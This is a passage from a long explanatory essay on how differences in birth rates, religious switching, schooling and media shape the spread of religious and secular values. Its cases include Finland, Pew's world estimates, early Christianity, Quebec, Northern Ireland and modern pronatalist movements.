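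Much of the Finnish gap comes from people who have no children. About a quarter of women without a religion were childless at 45, compared with about 15% of women in the state church. Among mothers, the difference was only about 0.15 children after allowing for the father's religion and for changes of partner.

Women who left religion had about 0.2 fewer children than those who stayed in the state church, roughly half the full gap. The earlier two-group example assumed that people who leave adopt the lower birth rate at once, but these women seem to have moved only partway toward it. Some of them may also have wanted small families before they left.

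The fertility gap is wider between people who attend services and everyone else. Peri-Rotem (2016), in *Religion and Fertility in Western Europe*, compared women born between 1930 and 1965 in Britain, France and the Netherlands, counting those who attended at least monthly as practising. In the youngest French group, practising Catholics averaged 2.6 children, Catholics who rarely attended averaged 1.9, and women with no religion averaged 1.7. Across birth cohorts, the gap grew in France and the Netherlands but narrowed in Britain, where the average for practising Catholics fell from 3.5 children to about 2.1 and then rose to 2.5.

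The samples of practising women were small and included only 53 members of the Dutch Reformed Church born after 1960. Peri-Rotem also had to rely on women's religion at the time of the interview, often long after their children were born, and having children may bring some parents back to church. Peri-Rotem therefore followed mothers for about three years after recording their religion. Practising Catholics in France and practising conservative Protestants in the Netherlands were more likely than women with no religion to have another child, although the French result was statistically weak. In Britain there was no difference.

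### Births, deaths and switching from 2010 to 2020

Pew Research Center's *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020* (2025) gives the first worldwide estimates of how many people leave and join religions. Pew, an American polling organisation, counts adults as having switched if their religion now differs from the one they had in childhood. It calls people unaffiliated if they say they have no religion, though many of them still hold religious beliefs. Among unaffiliated American adults, 54% believe in God or a universal spirit, according to Pew's *Religiously unaffiliated population change* (2025).

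| | Christians | Unaffiliated |
|---|---|---|
| Children per woman, 2010–2015 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Left, per 100 raised in the group | 17.1 | 7.5 |
| Joined, per 100 raised in the group | 5.5 | 24.2 |
| Change in number, 2010–2020 | +122 million | +270 million |
| Share of world population, 2010 | 30.6% | 23.3% |
| Share of world population, 2020 | 28.8% | 24.2% |

Christian women had one child more on average than unaffiliated women, but about three people left Christianity for each one who joined. About three people joined the unaffiliated for each one who left. The switching figures describe adults aged 18 to 54, so they cover several decades of departures. They don't count children raised without a religion by Christian parents as having left Christianity, so they miss some losses. For the 84 countries without survey data, Pew Research Center assumed that nobody switched.

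The rise in the unaffiliated share came from Europe and the Americas. The share rose by 13 percentage points in North America, 7 in Europe and 4 in Latin America and the Caribbean. In Asia and the Pacific, where 78% of unaffiliated people live, and in sub-Saharan Africa, their numbers grew by about 10%, slightly less than those of religious people.

Age also helped the unaffiliated in these regions. In most countries of Europe and the Americas they are younger than religious people, although worldwide they are older because so many live in China and Japan. In North America their median age in 2010 was 30, seven years below the region's. A group whose new members are mainly young adults has few deaths for several decades, which delays the effect of its low birth rate.

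The growth factor leaves out this temporary advantage. Ignoring child deaths, the table gives growth factors of about 1.19 for Christians (2.7 ÷ 2 × 0.884) and 0.99 for the unaffiliated (1.7 ÷ 2 × 1.167). If those rates lasted, the unaffiliated would eventually lose ground to Christians worldwide, despite their gains between 2010 and 2020. But world averages combine countries where almost nobody leaves religion with countries where millions do. Unaffiliated women had 4.3 children on average in sub-Saharan Africa, far more than Christian women worldwide, but 1.0 in Spain. The growth factors are therefore of little use for predicting what will happen in any one country.

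### A projection that expected less switching

Pew Research Center's *The Future of World Religions*, published in 2015, projected that the religiously unaffiliated would fall from 16% of the world's population in 2010 to 13% in 2050. It assumed that children start with their mother's religion and that recent switching patterns would continue in the 70 countries with suitable data. The unaffiliated would gain a net 61 million people from switching over the forty years, too few to offset their low birth rate.

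The world totals in the two studies are not comparable. The earlier study adjusted Chinese surveys to include people whose religious identity the surveys might miss, while the later one counts only those who say they have a religion, about 10% of China's population. This is the main reason the estimate of the unaffiliated share of the world's population in 2010 rose from 16% to 23%. But the starting figures for the United States, Europe and Latin America hardly changed, so the projection can be tested there.

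| Unaffiliated share | 2010, as estimated in 2015 | Projected for 2050 | Estimated for 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16% | 26% | 30% |
| Europe | 19% | 23% | 25% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 8% | 9% | 12% |

All three had passed the levels projected for 2050 by 2020. In the United States, the number of unaffiliated people rose by about 50 million in ten years, compared with about 5 million if it had grown only as fast as the country's population. The projection also included eight countries that would lose their Christian majorities by 2050, and at least five had done so by 2020.

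The model also gave births and deaths too much weight in explaining recent change. Pew Research Center's *The Changing Global Religious Landscape* (2017) used it to estimate that switching produced only 23% of the growth in the unaffiliated between 2010 and 2015. The 2025 study attributes their growth mainly to people leaving religion.

### How people come to hold secular values

Secular values spread partly through schooling. The Amish fathers in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* feared that high school would draw their children away from the church, and there is evidence of such an effect in the wider population. In *The Effect of Education on Religion*, Hungerman (2014) compared Canadians who had to stay in school for different lengths of time because provinces had raised their leaving ages. Each extra year of school made people about four percentage points less likely to name any religion later in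 life. Because the law set the extra time, not the pupils' own beliefs, this is better evidence that schooling reduces religious affiliation than the usual observation that graduates are less religious.

People who move to a city live and work among people with other beliefs, and often move away from the congregation they grew up in. Moving to a city also affects family size. In Kolk and Saarela's data, comparing women who live in the same municipality reduces the gap between church members and women without a religion from 0.38 children to 0.30.

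People also judge a belief by how others act on it. Ishii and Watanabe (2024), in *Cultural transmission and religious belief*, analysed a survey of 43 countries and regions. Adults born between 1971 and 1981 were more likely to believe in God if their parents had attended services every week, and also if many older people in their country took part in weekly religious activities. Parents' example seemed to matter more where the example of the wider society was unclear. The study can't rule out other explanations, such as inherited temperament. But if example does affect belief, parents who still believe but stop attending will pass on less belief to their own children and set a weaker example for other people's.

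People may also copy the small families of those with high status, one of the explanations in Colleran's review. The psychologist Lesley Newson has proposed that relatives matter too, because they have an evolutionary interest in one another's children and so should encourage births more than friends or colleagues do. She suggests that as people move away for school and work, a smaller share of their conversation is with family, and the community's norms about children slowly change. In *Influences on Communication About Reproduction*, Newson, Postmes, Lea and colleagues (2007) used role-play to test whether relatives encourage births more. People gave advice more favourable to having children when they played a relative than when they played a friend. A mathematical model in the same paper shows how such a difference could keep shifting norms long after contact with relatives has fallen,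 which would help explain why birth rates go on declining for generations after a country modernises. However, role-play shows what people think a mother would say, which may differ from what mothers say to their daughters.

### Soap operas in Brazil

The effect of mass media is easier to isolate, because television reached different places at different times. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012) studies the Brazilian network Rede Globo, whose evening soap operas, or novelas, drew audiences from every social class. Brazilian women had about six children each in 1960 and fewer than three by 1991. Families in the novelas were much smaller. Of the leading female characters under 50 in 115 novelas from 1965 to 1999, 72% had no children and 21% had one.

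Globo's signal spread across the country over several decades. La Ferrara and colleagues compared how births changed in areas that gained the signal with how they changed over the same years in areas that did not yet have it. The signal reduced a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by about 5%, comparable to the effect of one to two more years of schooling. The reduction was largest among poorer women and among women in the middle and later part of their childbearing years. The age pattern suggests that couples stopped having children sooner rather than starting later.

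The researchers found no drop in births before the signal arrived, which suggests that Globo didn't simply expand first into places where births were about to fall anyway. They also had some evidence that the novelas themselves mattered, since parents in areas with the signal were much more likely to name their babies after that year's main characters. Still, for a family with four children, a 5% reduction is only 0.2 children, so television can account for only a small part of Brazil's decline.

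### Smaller families among religious people

Novelas could influence Brazilians who stayed in the Catholic Church. Schooling, city life and distance from relatives can also lower births among people who keep their religion. These influences therefore help secular values in two ways, by drawing people out of religious groups and by reducing the number of children born to those who stay. When practising Catholics in Britain went from 3.5 children to about two, the Catholic advantage in births shrank without anyone having to leave the Church.

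Marriage has a similar effect. In Finland, parents whose partner belonged to a different religious category had about 0.15 fewer children than those whose partner shared theirs. As the secular population grows, religious people will probably marry into it more often, unless their community discourages such marriages.

Liberal values can also spread without any change of religion. In Akaliyski and colleagues' figures, changes of opinion within countries affected support for women's equality more than faster population growth in less egalitarian countries did.

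### Kaufmann's forecast

Eric Kaufmann argued in *Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth?* (2010) that secular gains of this kind would run out. In his account, people with weak ties to religion leave first, and those who remain are more committed, have more children and keep more of them in the faith. Switching then slows, and birth rates determine which side grows. Kaufmann expected strict religious groups to lead the religious recovery, including the Amish, Haredim, and evangelical Protestants and Mormons in the United States.

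Some of the later evidence fits this account. Peri-Rotem found that church attendance fell much less between people born in the 1960s and those born in the 1970s than it had between earlier generations. Kaufmann's argument also predicts the growing gap in births between practising and other women in France and the Netherlands. Strict groups have also grown as a share of some religions. Conservative Protestants made up about 10% of every Dutch generation born between 1930 and 1979, while the Catholic and Dutch Reformed shares shrank. But practising conservative Protestants had large families, averaging 3.5 children in the oldest generation and 2.6 in the youngest. If their share stayed at 10%, enough people must have left to cancel most of that advantage.

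Kaufmann's forecast has so far failed in the United States. Christians fell from 78% of the population in 2010 to 64% in 2020. Kaufmann expected white evangelical Protestants to benefit from their larger families, but they fell from 17% of Americans in 2013 to 13% in 2025, according to PRRI's *Census of American Religion* (2026). The Amish and Haredim have grown much as he expected, but outside Israel such groups are too small to affect national totals.

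Kaufmann's conclusion looks stronger for the world as a whole, though mainly because of differences between countries. The number of Muslims rose by 347 million between 2010 and 2020, almost entirely through births, while religiously unaffiliated people became a smaller share of the population in Asia and Africa. Even so, the religious share of the world's population fell from 76.7% to 75.8%. Some of the changes he predicted are not due for decades, and the growth factors calculated above point in the direction he predicted. He was mainly wrong about timing, because he underestimated how many people were still ready to leave their religion.

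### Whether secularisation has paused in the United States

The share of Americans who are Christian has changed little in surveys since 2020, and Pew Research Center says the decline may have levelled off, at least temporarily. About 29% of adults were religiously unaffiliated in its 2023–24 survey, almost the same as its 2020 estimate for people of all ages. This could be the slowdown that Kaufmann predicted.

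How long the pause in religious decline lasts depends on the young. Pew Research Center explains that religion declined in the past mainly because older, more religious generations died and less religious ones took their place. People of every generation also became less religious as they aged. When they stop doing so, the effect of generational replacement can be hidden for a few years. But younger adults are still less likely to be Christian than older ones, so the decline should resume unless they become more religious with age or the next generation is more religious than they are.

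Earlier projections for the United States, reprinted by Portside, showed that the Christian share would continue to fall and the unaffiliated share to rise even if nobody switched affiliation after 2020. Larger religious families would need several decades to reverse the trend, because their additional children have to grow up while the large Christian generations born in the mid-twentieth century die. Five or six years of stable shares are therefore too few to show that births have begun to outweigh switching.

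### How much switching is enough

The amount of switching that secular people need depends on the birth gap and on how common they already are. Take a population of 100 adults, 30 of them secular, with the Finnish women's birth rates. The 70 religious adults have 70 children and the 30 secular adults have about 24.5, so without switching the secular share falls from 30% to 26%. To keep it at 30%, about 4 of the 70 religious children, or 5.6%, have to become secular, after subtracting any who move the other way. In general, leaving out migration and child deaths:

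net share of religious children who must leave = secular share × (1 − secular children per woman ÷ religious children per woman)

The table applies this to the Finnish gap, the gap between practising Catholics and women without a religion in France, and the gap in the earlier two-group example.

| Secular share now | Finnish gap (2.00 and 1.63) | French gap (2.6 and 1.7) | Two-group example (6 and 1.6) |
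|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 3% | 7% |
| 30% | 6% | 10% | 22% |
| 50% | 9% | 17% | 37% |
| 70% | 13% | 24% | 51% |
| 90% | 17% | 31% | 66% |

Americans have been leaving religion fast enough to pass this test. *Why Do Some People Stay in Their Religion and Others Leave* (Hinduism Today, 2025) reports that 20% of all adults say they grew up in a religion and now have none, which is more than a fifth of those raised in one. If people who join a religion offset about a third of that loss, as they do worldwide, the net loss is around 15%. With 30% of the population unaffiliated, only 10% is needed, even if the birth gap is as wide as in France. But the survey includes adults of all ages, many of whom left long ago, and younger people may behave differently.

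The share of religious children who must leave to keep the secular share steady also rises as secular people become more common, because there are fewer religious families to supply new members and more secular families whose low birth rate must be offset. If 15% continued to leave in every generation, the secular share would settle at about 43% with the French gap and 81% with the Finnish one. If Kaufmann is right that the people who remain are harder to persuade, the share who leave will fall as the share needed rises. With the French gap, a country already 70% secular would need 24% of religious children to leave to stay at that level. If only 10% left, the religious share would start to grow again.

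## When differences in births changed religious and political balances

Differences in births have outweighed people switching churches at least once in a large modern population. Over the twentieth century, conservative Protestant churches in the United States, such as the Southern Baptists and Pentecostals, grew relative to "mainline" churches, such as the Methodists, Presbyterians and Episcopalians. In 1972 Dean Kelley argued that strict churches attract members because they ask more of them. According to Christianity Today's *Tell Me Again* (2004), Kelley's idea shaped the debate for three decades, until a team of sociologists replied that conservative Protestants had mostly had more children.

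### Conservative and mainline Protestants

*The Demographic Imperative in Religious Change in the United States* (Hout, Greeley and Wilde, 2001) used the General Social Survey, in which Americans report which church they belong to and which they grew up in. Mainline churches had 57% of Protestants in 1973 and 47% in 1998. Their share was 22 percentage points lower among Protestants born in 1973 than among those born in 1903.

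Among women born early in the twentieth century, those in conservative churches had about one child more than those in mainline churches. The gap fell to half a child for women born around 1920 and to 0.15 for women born in 1951. Conservative women also had their children earlier. Hout and colleagues built a model that projects each generation from the one before, then ran it with only one source of change at a time.

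| What the model allows to vary | Share of the mainline decline it produces |
|---|---|
| Births only | 76% |
| Switching from mainline to conservative churches only | 4% |
| Switching from conservative to mainline churches only | 36% |
| All switching, with equal births | 43% |
| Births and all switching | 105% |

The parts overlap, so they add up to more than the whole. For example, the births-only figure counts every child of a conservative family as a future conservative, including those who later joined a mainline church.

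Kelley's explanation fails because about 13% of people raised in mainline churches moved to conservative ones in every generation, with no upward trend. Meanwhile, the share of people raised as conservatives who moved to mainline churches fell from 21% to 9%. Joining a mainline church had once been part of rising in social status. Among conservatives with more education than their parents, the share who joined one fell from 27% for those born in 1925 to 11% for those born in 1973. So by the last generation, conservative churches had begun to gain from switching, although they were no better at winning converts than before.

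The 76% estimate depends on some rough inputs. Hout and colleagues had no fertility figures by church for women born before 1903, so they extrapolated backwards, and they assumed that both groups had the same death rates. The estimate also includes people aged 25 to 34, many of whom had not settled on a church. Without them, births would explain 93% of the decline.

Literal belief in the Bible became less common in the growing churches. Among conservative Protestants born before 1940, 65% took the Bible literally, compared with 51% of those born later. Hout and colleagues expected births to stop favouring conservatives among new generations because the fertility gap had almost closed. They expected older generations to keep raising the conservative share of living Protestants for decades. Their caution was justified, as the further evangelical growth that Kaufmann expected from large families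 did not happen.

### Early Christianity

Births can explain only a small part of Christian growth in the Roman Empire. In *Reconstructing the Rise of Christianity*, the sociologist Rodney Stark starts with about 1,000 Christians in the year 40 and ends with the 5 to 7 million that scholars generally accept for the year 300. Growth of 40% per decade, roughly the Mormon rate over the past century, would produce this increase without mass conversions.

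Stark's growth rate for Christians is 3.4% a year, almost exactly the rate at which the Haredi population grows today. Haredim reach it through births, but nearly all their children survive. *Parkin on Bagnall and Frier, Demography of Roman Egypt* (Parkin 1995) reviews a study that used about 300 surviving census returns to estimate life expectancy at birth at around 22.5 years. Even if half of all Christian children had lived to have families of their own, a generous assumption, each woman would have needed to have about 11 children to sustain Stark's rate by births alone.

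Stark's *The Role of Women in Christian Growth* attributes the growth of Christianity partly to births, arguing that pagans had too few children to replace themselves while Christians had more than enough. Pagan families often abandoned newborn girls, which left a shortage of women, and many women died or became infertile after abortions. Many men avoided marriage despite Augustus's penalties for staying single. Christians condemned abortion and infanticide, expected husbands to be faithful, and attracted more women than men. In Stark's example, if converts were two-thirds female and the church grew by 30% per decade, it would be 62% female within fifty years. Many of these women would have married pagans and raised Christian children.

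Stark concedes that he cannot estimate from the data how much births contributed, and claims only a "nontrivial portion". Even a small advantage in births matters, because it compounds. If Christian births exceeded deaths by 0.5% a year and conversion supplied the rest of the growth, births alone would have turned 1,000 Christians into about 3,700 by the year 300, but without that 0.5% the total would have been about 1.7 million instead of 6.3 million.

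The historian Ehrman values the growth calculations in Stark's book, but he says in *How Fast Did Early Christianity Grow* that specialists in early Christianity received the book badly, faulting its reasoning and its uncritical use of ancient sources. The evidence for Christian fertility illustrates the problem. Stark quotes the Christian writer Minucius Felix, who said that the number of Christians rose daily because of their way of life, but this could just as well describe converts.

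The Egyptian census returns are also evidence against Stark's argument. Women went on having children late into their fertile years, so Parkin agrees with the study that contraception and abortion did little to limit births. Infanticide was apparently uncommon too. The main limits were breastfeeding, abstinence after childbirth, and older widows and divorced women not remarrying. Stark reports that Christians respected widowhood and mildly discouraged remarriage, which would have reduced their births. But Egypt may not have been typical, and no returns survive from Alexandria, its largest city.

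Where Christians lived may have mattered more than what they believed about children. Early Christianity was mainly a religion of towns, and *Even In Ancient Roman Egypt, Urban Women had Lower Fertility* (Hauer, Brewster and Brooks, 2024) estimates about 3.4 children per woman in Egyptian towns and 8.6 in the countryside, with wide margins of error. The Institute for Family Studies' *Sex Cults Won't Raise Fertility, But Faithful Marriage Can* finds from Latin inscriptions that commoners and slaves had the smallest families and elites had comparatively large ones. This supports Stark's claim that ordinary Romans had few children, but not the idea that the upper class failed to reproduce.

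Christians gained power long before they were a majority. When Constantine began to favour the church in 312, they were perhaps a tenth of the empire's population, by Stark's figures. By the 390s, emperors had banned pagan sacrifice, denying pagans the toleration Christians had once asked for. This state support makes it even harder to attribute Christianity's later growth to family size.

### The Shakers

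The Shakers, a Christian sect whose founders came to America from England in 1774, had no births within the community because every member was celibate. Census research cited by Stark found that about two-thirds of them were women in the later nineteenth century. That is a slightly larger share than in his account of the early church, but the surplus of women added no births.

The Shakers were celibate, so each member had to recruit one replacement just to keep the community the same size. For a while they recruited more than that, and membership reached several thousand before the Civil War. Orphans and other children they took in added to the numbers, but most of those children left when they grew up. Recruitment then nearly stopped, and only a handful of Shakers remain, in Maine.

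A value that requires celibacy can persist if other people's children adopt it. Catholic monastic orders have lasted many centuries because they can recruit from the families in their church. The Shakers required celibacy of all members, so they depended entirely on recruits from outside.

### Quebec

High birth rates can also stop a group's share from falling. France gave up Canada in 1763, leaving about 70,000 French-speaking settlers. Few immigrants followed them from France, yet by 1961 more than five million Canadians were of French origin, even though about 900,000 people had left Quebec for the United States between 1840 and 1930. Nearly all of this growth came from births. The French share of Canada's population barely changed, from 31% in 1871 to 30% in 1961, because most immigrants from elsewhere joined the English-speaking population.

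French Canadian nationalists called their people's high birth rate *la revanche des berceaux*, the revenge of the cradles. At the birth rates of the mid-1920s, a woman in Quebec would have had a little over four children, compared with about three in neighbouring Ontario. By around 1960, the baby boom had closed the gap, with both provinces at nearly four.

Then the community's values changed within a generation. From 1960 the provincial government took over schools, hospitals and welfare from the Catholic Church, in what Quebecers call the Quiet Revolution. More than four in five Quebec Catholics attended Mass every week in the late 1950s, but fewer than a third did by 1990. Fertility fell below replacement around 1970 and reached about 1.4 in the late 1980s. Church Life Journal's *Sex and Secularization* treats a sharp fall in births as an early sign of secularisation. In Quebec, births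 and Mass attendance declined so close together that it is hard to say which began to fall first.

French speakers used their numbers to gain power in the same years. Quebec made French its only official language in 1974, and in 1995 the vote for sovereignty fell about half a percentage point short of a majority. In 2019 the province banned teachers and some other public employees from wearing religious symbols at work. Quebec's large Catholic families had succeeded in passing on their language, but their grandchildren abandoned much of the religion that the priests who praised those families had hoped to preserve.

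### Northern Ireland

When Britain partitioned Ireland in 1921, it drew the border so that Northern Ireland would have a Protestant majority. Most Protestants were unionists, who wanted to stay in the United Kingdom, and most Catholics were nationalists, who wanted a united Ireland. Catholic families were larger for most of the century. But Catholics also emigrated more, and their share of the population was about 35% in 1961, hardly higher than at partition.

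FactCheckNI's *Demographics of NI* reports that the Catholic share of the population fell after the 1860s, began to rise slowly from the 1930s and passed its 1861 level only in 2021. The 1981 figures are incomplete because some Catholics boycotted that census. Later censuses also count people by the religion they grew up in, and the figures below, from The Independent and BBC's *Census 2021*, use that measure.

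| Religious background | 2001 | 2011 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholic | 43.8% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Protestant or other Christian | 53.1% | 48.4% | 43.5% |
| None or another religion | 3.1% | 6.5% | 10.8% |

In 2021, people from Catholic backgrounds in Northern Ireland outnumbered those from Protestant backgrounds for the first time. Over the previous twenty years, the Catholic share had risen by only 1.9 percentage points, while the Protestant share had fallen by 9.6. Growth in the share with no religious background made up most of the difference. The census does not separate births from deaths and migration, but it seems that earlier Catholic births brought the two groups close in size and that Protestant decline then caused most of the shift. Neither group has a majority. FactCheckNI's *Does Northern Ireland have a majority Catholic population?* reports that only 42% of people currently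 call themselves Catholic.

For decades, Catholics in Northern Ireland could be the majority in a place without holding power there. In Derry, Catholics were a clear majority, but unionists controlled the council until the late 1960s by drawing the ward boundaries in their favour. Only householders and their spouses could vote in most local elections, so some unionist councils were slow to house Catholics. Since the 1998 peace agreement, unionists and nationalists have had to share the government, and its two leaders have equal powers whichever side is larger.

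The nationalist party Sinn Féin came first in the 2022 election to the Northern Ireland Assembly, partly because unionists had split their votes, and its leader in Northern Ireland became First Minister in 2024. Unionists still won 37 seats to the nationalists' 35, and 18 went to parties aligned with neither side. As with the Haredi parties in Israel, the effect of births on who held office depended on the rules and the state of the other parties.

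A Catholic upbringing does not guarantee nationalist views. The official 2021 counts in NISRA's *National Identity (8 Categories) by Religion or Religion Brought Up In* show that about 60% of people from Catholic backgrounds described themselves as Irish only, 21% as Northern Irish only and 7% as British only. Among people from Protestant backgrounds, 58% chose British only and 18% Northern Irish only. A forecast of a vote on Irish unity based only on the number of Catholics would therefore overstate support for unity.

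### American opinion with equal family sizes

Differences in births can also shift opinion on a single issue. Vogl and Freese (2020), in *Differential fertility makes society more conservative on family values*, measured this effect for abortion and same-sex marriage, using answers that 12,017 American adults gave to the General Social Survey between 2004 and 2018.

A survey of adults gives large families more weight than small ones because each large family has more children who can be surveyed. Vogl and Freese corrected for this by giving each person a weight of 1 divided by the number of children in the family they grew up in, so that every family counted once. For example, suppose 100 families have one child each and 100 have four. If 30% of the only children and 50% of the children from four-child families grow up to oppose a law, 230 of the 500 people oppose it, or 46%. Counting each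 family once gives 40%, so unequal family sizes added six points.

In the real data, 57% of adults opposed legal abortion for any reason a woman might have, compared with 53% after reweighting. Opposition to same-sex marriage was 41% in the real data and 38% after reweighting. People from larger families were more religious and less educated on average, and these differences explained most of the link between family size and opinion.

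Opposition to same-sex marriage nonetheless fell from 58% in 2004 to 25% in 2018. It fell about equally among people from families of every size, so changes of mind far outweighed the effect of differences in births. As the number of opponents shrank, differences in births accounted for a larger share of those who remained. In 2018 there were 54.8 million opponents, 7.9 million more than there would have been if opinion had been unrelated to family size.

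The comparison holds opinions fixed while changing family size. Vogl and Freese point out that if parents had equal numbers of children, they might also raise them differently. The main estimate leaves out childless people in the previous generation, but a version that allows for them gives similar results. The main estimate also covers the effect of only one generation's births, and does not show how far a lasting difference in births would eventually move opinion.

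Policy did not follow these small shifts. The Supreme Court established a nationwide right to same-sex marriage in 2015, when opposition was falling fast. In 2022 it ended the constitutional right to abortion, although opinion had been fairly stable for decades. New appointments to the Court had more to do with that decision than the size of conservative families did.

### Conservatives, liberals and parties

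The Institute for Family Studies' *The Conservative Fertility Advantage* reports that conservatives have more children than liberals and say they want more. It also links fertility to voting in the 2020 presidential election. But Vogl and Freese found no difference in the number of children between Republicans and other Americans in data up to 2018. Adults with more siblings were less likely to be Republican, because Black Americans came from larger families on average and mostly supported the Democrats. The link almost disappeared among white Americans alone and among Black Americans alone. Views on taxes, immigration and guns were also only weakly related to family size.

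A later article in Christianity Today reports that births have fallen much more among non-religious Americans than among the devout, leaving the widest gap on record. Zhang, in *Religious affiliation, religiosity, and male and female fertility*, found that differences between religious groups were shrinking, but that people with stronger beliefs had larger families. Together, these findings suggest that how devout Americans are now matters more for births than which church they belong to.

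Even a clear gap in birth rates between conservatives and liberals would change election results slowly. Suppose that a country is evenly split, that conservatives have 20% more children than liberals, and that 70% of children keep their parents' politics while the rest switch. After one generation, conservatives would make up 51.8% of the population. If nothing else changed, their share would level off at about 53%. That could decide close elections, but parties change their policies to win back a majority, and a generation is long enough for them to do so several times.

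### Fears of being outbred

People have often argued against minorities by warning that they would overwhelm the majority by having more children. In the early 1900s, Theodore Roosevelt accused native-born Americans of "race suicide" for having small families, while others warned about the birth rates of Catholic and Jewish immigrants. These fears helped build support for the 1924 law that sharply cut immigration from southern and eastern Europe. By the 1970s, American Catholics and Protestants had families of about the same size.

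Hindu nationalists have long claimed that Muslims will become India's majority by having more children. According to India's National Family Health Survey, Muslim fertility fell from 4.4 children per woman in 1992–93 to 2.36 in 2019–21, while Hindu fertility fell from 3.3 to 1.94, so the gap shrank from 1.1 children to 0.4. In the 2011 census, 14% of Indians were Muslim and 80% were Hindu. If the 2019–21 fertility rates never changed and nobody switched religion, Muslims would need nearly nine generations, or more than 250 years, to equal Hindus in number.

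In Israel, Muslim women had about nine children each in the early 1960s, and a projection from that rate would have made Jews a minority within decades. Arab women now have 2.6, fewer than Jewish women when Haredim are included. Similar fears of being outnumbered have also inspired violence. The man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019 opened his manifesto with a complaint about birth rates.

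These forecasts err mainly by assuming that a gap in birth rates will last. Minorities often have larger families because they are poorer, more rural or less educated than the majority, and the gap narrows as those differences do. But some groups, such as the Amish, keep their birth rates high by living apart, and the Haredi share of Israel's population is growing. Discrimination can also prolong a gap, because a fearful majority that shuts a minority out of good schools and jobs holds back the changes that usually lower birth rates.

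## Pronatalist movements that use children to pass on a worldview

Most of the communities described so far had large families because their religion or way of life encouraged it. Members of some movements now have large families, or recommend them, partly to make their values more common.

Some pronatalists want more births from everyone, while others want more children who hold particular values. A government worried about pensions has the first aim. Kristijan Fidanovski, interviewed in Review of Democracy's *Progressive Pronatalism?* (2026), hopes to achieve something similar through social-democratic policy. The writer Peachy Keenan has the second aim. "We don't really want to market natalism to the progressive feminists," she told a conference in 2023, according to NPR's *They say they want Americans to have more babies* (2025). If births rose by a fifth in every group and retention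 stayed the same, the population would grow faster, but the rise would not help any group gain on another. To gain share, a movement needs a higher growth factor than its neighbours.

### Quiverfull

Quiverfull is a loose movement of mostly American evangelical Protestants who reject all birth control, including timing sex to avoid pregnancy. The name comes from Psalm 127, which compares children to a warrior's arrows and calls the man with a full quiver happy. Mary Pride's book *The Way Home* (1985), which rejected both feminism and family planning, supplied many of the early arguments. Rick and Jan Hess published *A Full Quiver* a few years later.

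Many Quiverfull parents see having children simply as obedience to God. The Hesses also saw it as a way to gain influence. They calculated that if eight million Christian couples had at least six children each, their ranks could reach 550 million within a century. To reach that total, each generation would have to be three times the size of the last for about three generations, with nobody leaving. If half the children left in each generation, the original 16 million adults would become a generation of 54 million instead of 432 million.

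The movement has no membership list. The journalist Kathryn Joyce, who wrote the best-known book about it, estimated in 2006 that it had thousands of families, or perhaps the low tens of thousands. Ten thousand couples with eight children each would total 100,000 people, about a quarter of the number of Amish.

No survey seems to have followed Quiverfull children into adulthood, so nobody knows what share of them stay in the movement. A commenter on the blog Overcoming Bias claimed, without a source, that the movement struggles to keep its children. Most of the evidence comes from people who left. Vyckie Garrison, a mother of seven, started the website No Longer Quivering in 2009, and adults from conservative home-schooling families founded Homeschoolers Anonymous in 2013. Former members describe older daughters raising their siblings, poor schooling, and fathers who controlled courtship.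 People who publish such accounts probably had worse experiences than most.

People can also leave the movement without leaving the faith. Jill Dillard and Jinger Vuolo, two of the 19 Duggar children known from reality television, published memoirs in 2023 that rejected the teachings of Bill Gothard, the minister their parents followed. Their parents do not call themselves Quiverfull. Both daughters are still Christians, so a survey of religion would count them as retained, although they have dropped much of what made their upbringing distinctive.

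### The Collinses' family culture

Malcolm and Simone Collins, a couple who moved from the technology business to rural Pennsylvania, want large families without giving up women's education, new technology or openness to outside ideas. In Clearer Thinking's *Why are birth rates plummeting?* (2023), they argue that modern culture can't survive by converting other people's children. Converts have small families, so each generation descends more from people who resisted conversion. This process is close to Rowthorn's model, with resistance to persuasion in place of a religious disposition, and would be similarly slow.

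In response, they are designing a culture to last for generations. They have invented a religion, Techno-Puritanism, with its own holidays. According to Mother Jones, its followers revere their own distant descendants, who they believe guide events from the future.

The design includes a theory of how to keep children in the culture, which Malcolm explains in Baxter's *They became the internet’s most hated couple with their pronatalist lifestyle*. He thinks Orthodox Jewish children stay partly because outsiders tease them for their clothes and names, which makes their own community feel kinder. So the Collinses have given their children names such as Octavian George and Industry Americus. They also allow crude jokes and pretend gunfights that school forbids, so that home feels freer than the outside world. Octavian went to the local kindergarten at five, and Simone said the aim was to "inoculate"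 the children against mainstream culture by exposing them to it.

They have since moved towards isolation. *Pronatalism is Desperate to Recruit Women Into Its Bizarre, Dark Reality* (Baxter, 2026) reports that they have withdrawn their children from school and expect AI to take over much of education. By September 2026 they had five children, the oldest aged six, and had chosen an embryo for a sixth.

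The couple often point out that if they have eight children, and their descendants do the same for eleven generations, their descendants will outnumber everyone now alive. The arithmetic is correct, since 8^11 is about 8.6 billion, but reaching that number requires every descendant to marry an outsider. For the culture to grow as fast as the family, all those spouses would have to adopt it. If people marry within the culture, as the Amish do, it takes two members to produce each set of eight children. The table gives the size of the eleventh generation descended from one founding couple, counting only those who stay in the culture.

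| Share of children who stay | All spouses are converts | All spouses grew up in the culture |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.6 billion | 8.4 million |
| 85% | 1.4 billion | 1.4 million |
| 50% | 4.2 million | 4,096 |
| 25% | 2,048 | 2 |

The second column describes an average couple in a larger community, since one family's children could not marry each other. The Collinses say they don't need everyone to join them, only enough families with durable cultures for their children to live among. No one can know before the late 2030s whether their own children will stay.

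### The Natal Conferences

The Collinses are the best-known speakers at the Natal Conference, or NatalCon. Kevin Dolan, a former data scientist and father of six, held the first one in Austin, Texas, in 2023. The second, in March 2025, drew about 200 people, twice as many as the first. Jacobin's *“NatalCon” and the Contradictions of the Pronatalist Right* (2025) reports that tickets cost $1,000 and that a matchmaking event failed because there were so few women. Simone Collins said at least six female speakers had withdrawn because they were pregnant.

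Reporters divide the participants into "trads", who are mostly religious and favour traditional roles for men and women, and a "tech" camp interested in fertility treatment and genetic screening. The two camps disagree about how embryos should be treated. The Drift describes a religious critic who objects that embryo selection destroys unhealthy embryos instead of healing them. But Compact's *Can Natalism Be Normal*, by a conference attendee, reports that even many conservatives at the conference saw little wrong with reproductive technology. Simone Collins herself told Mother Jones that IVF would not noticeably raise birth rates.

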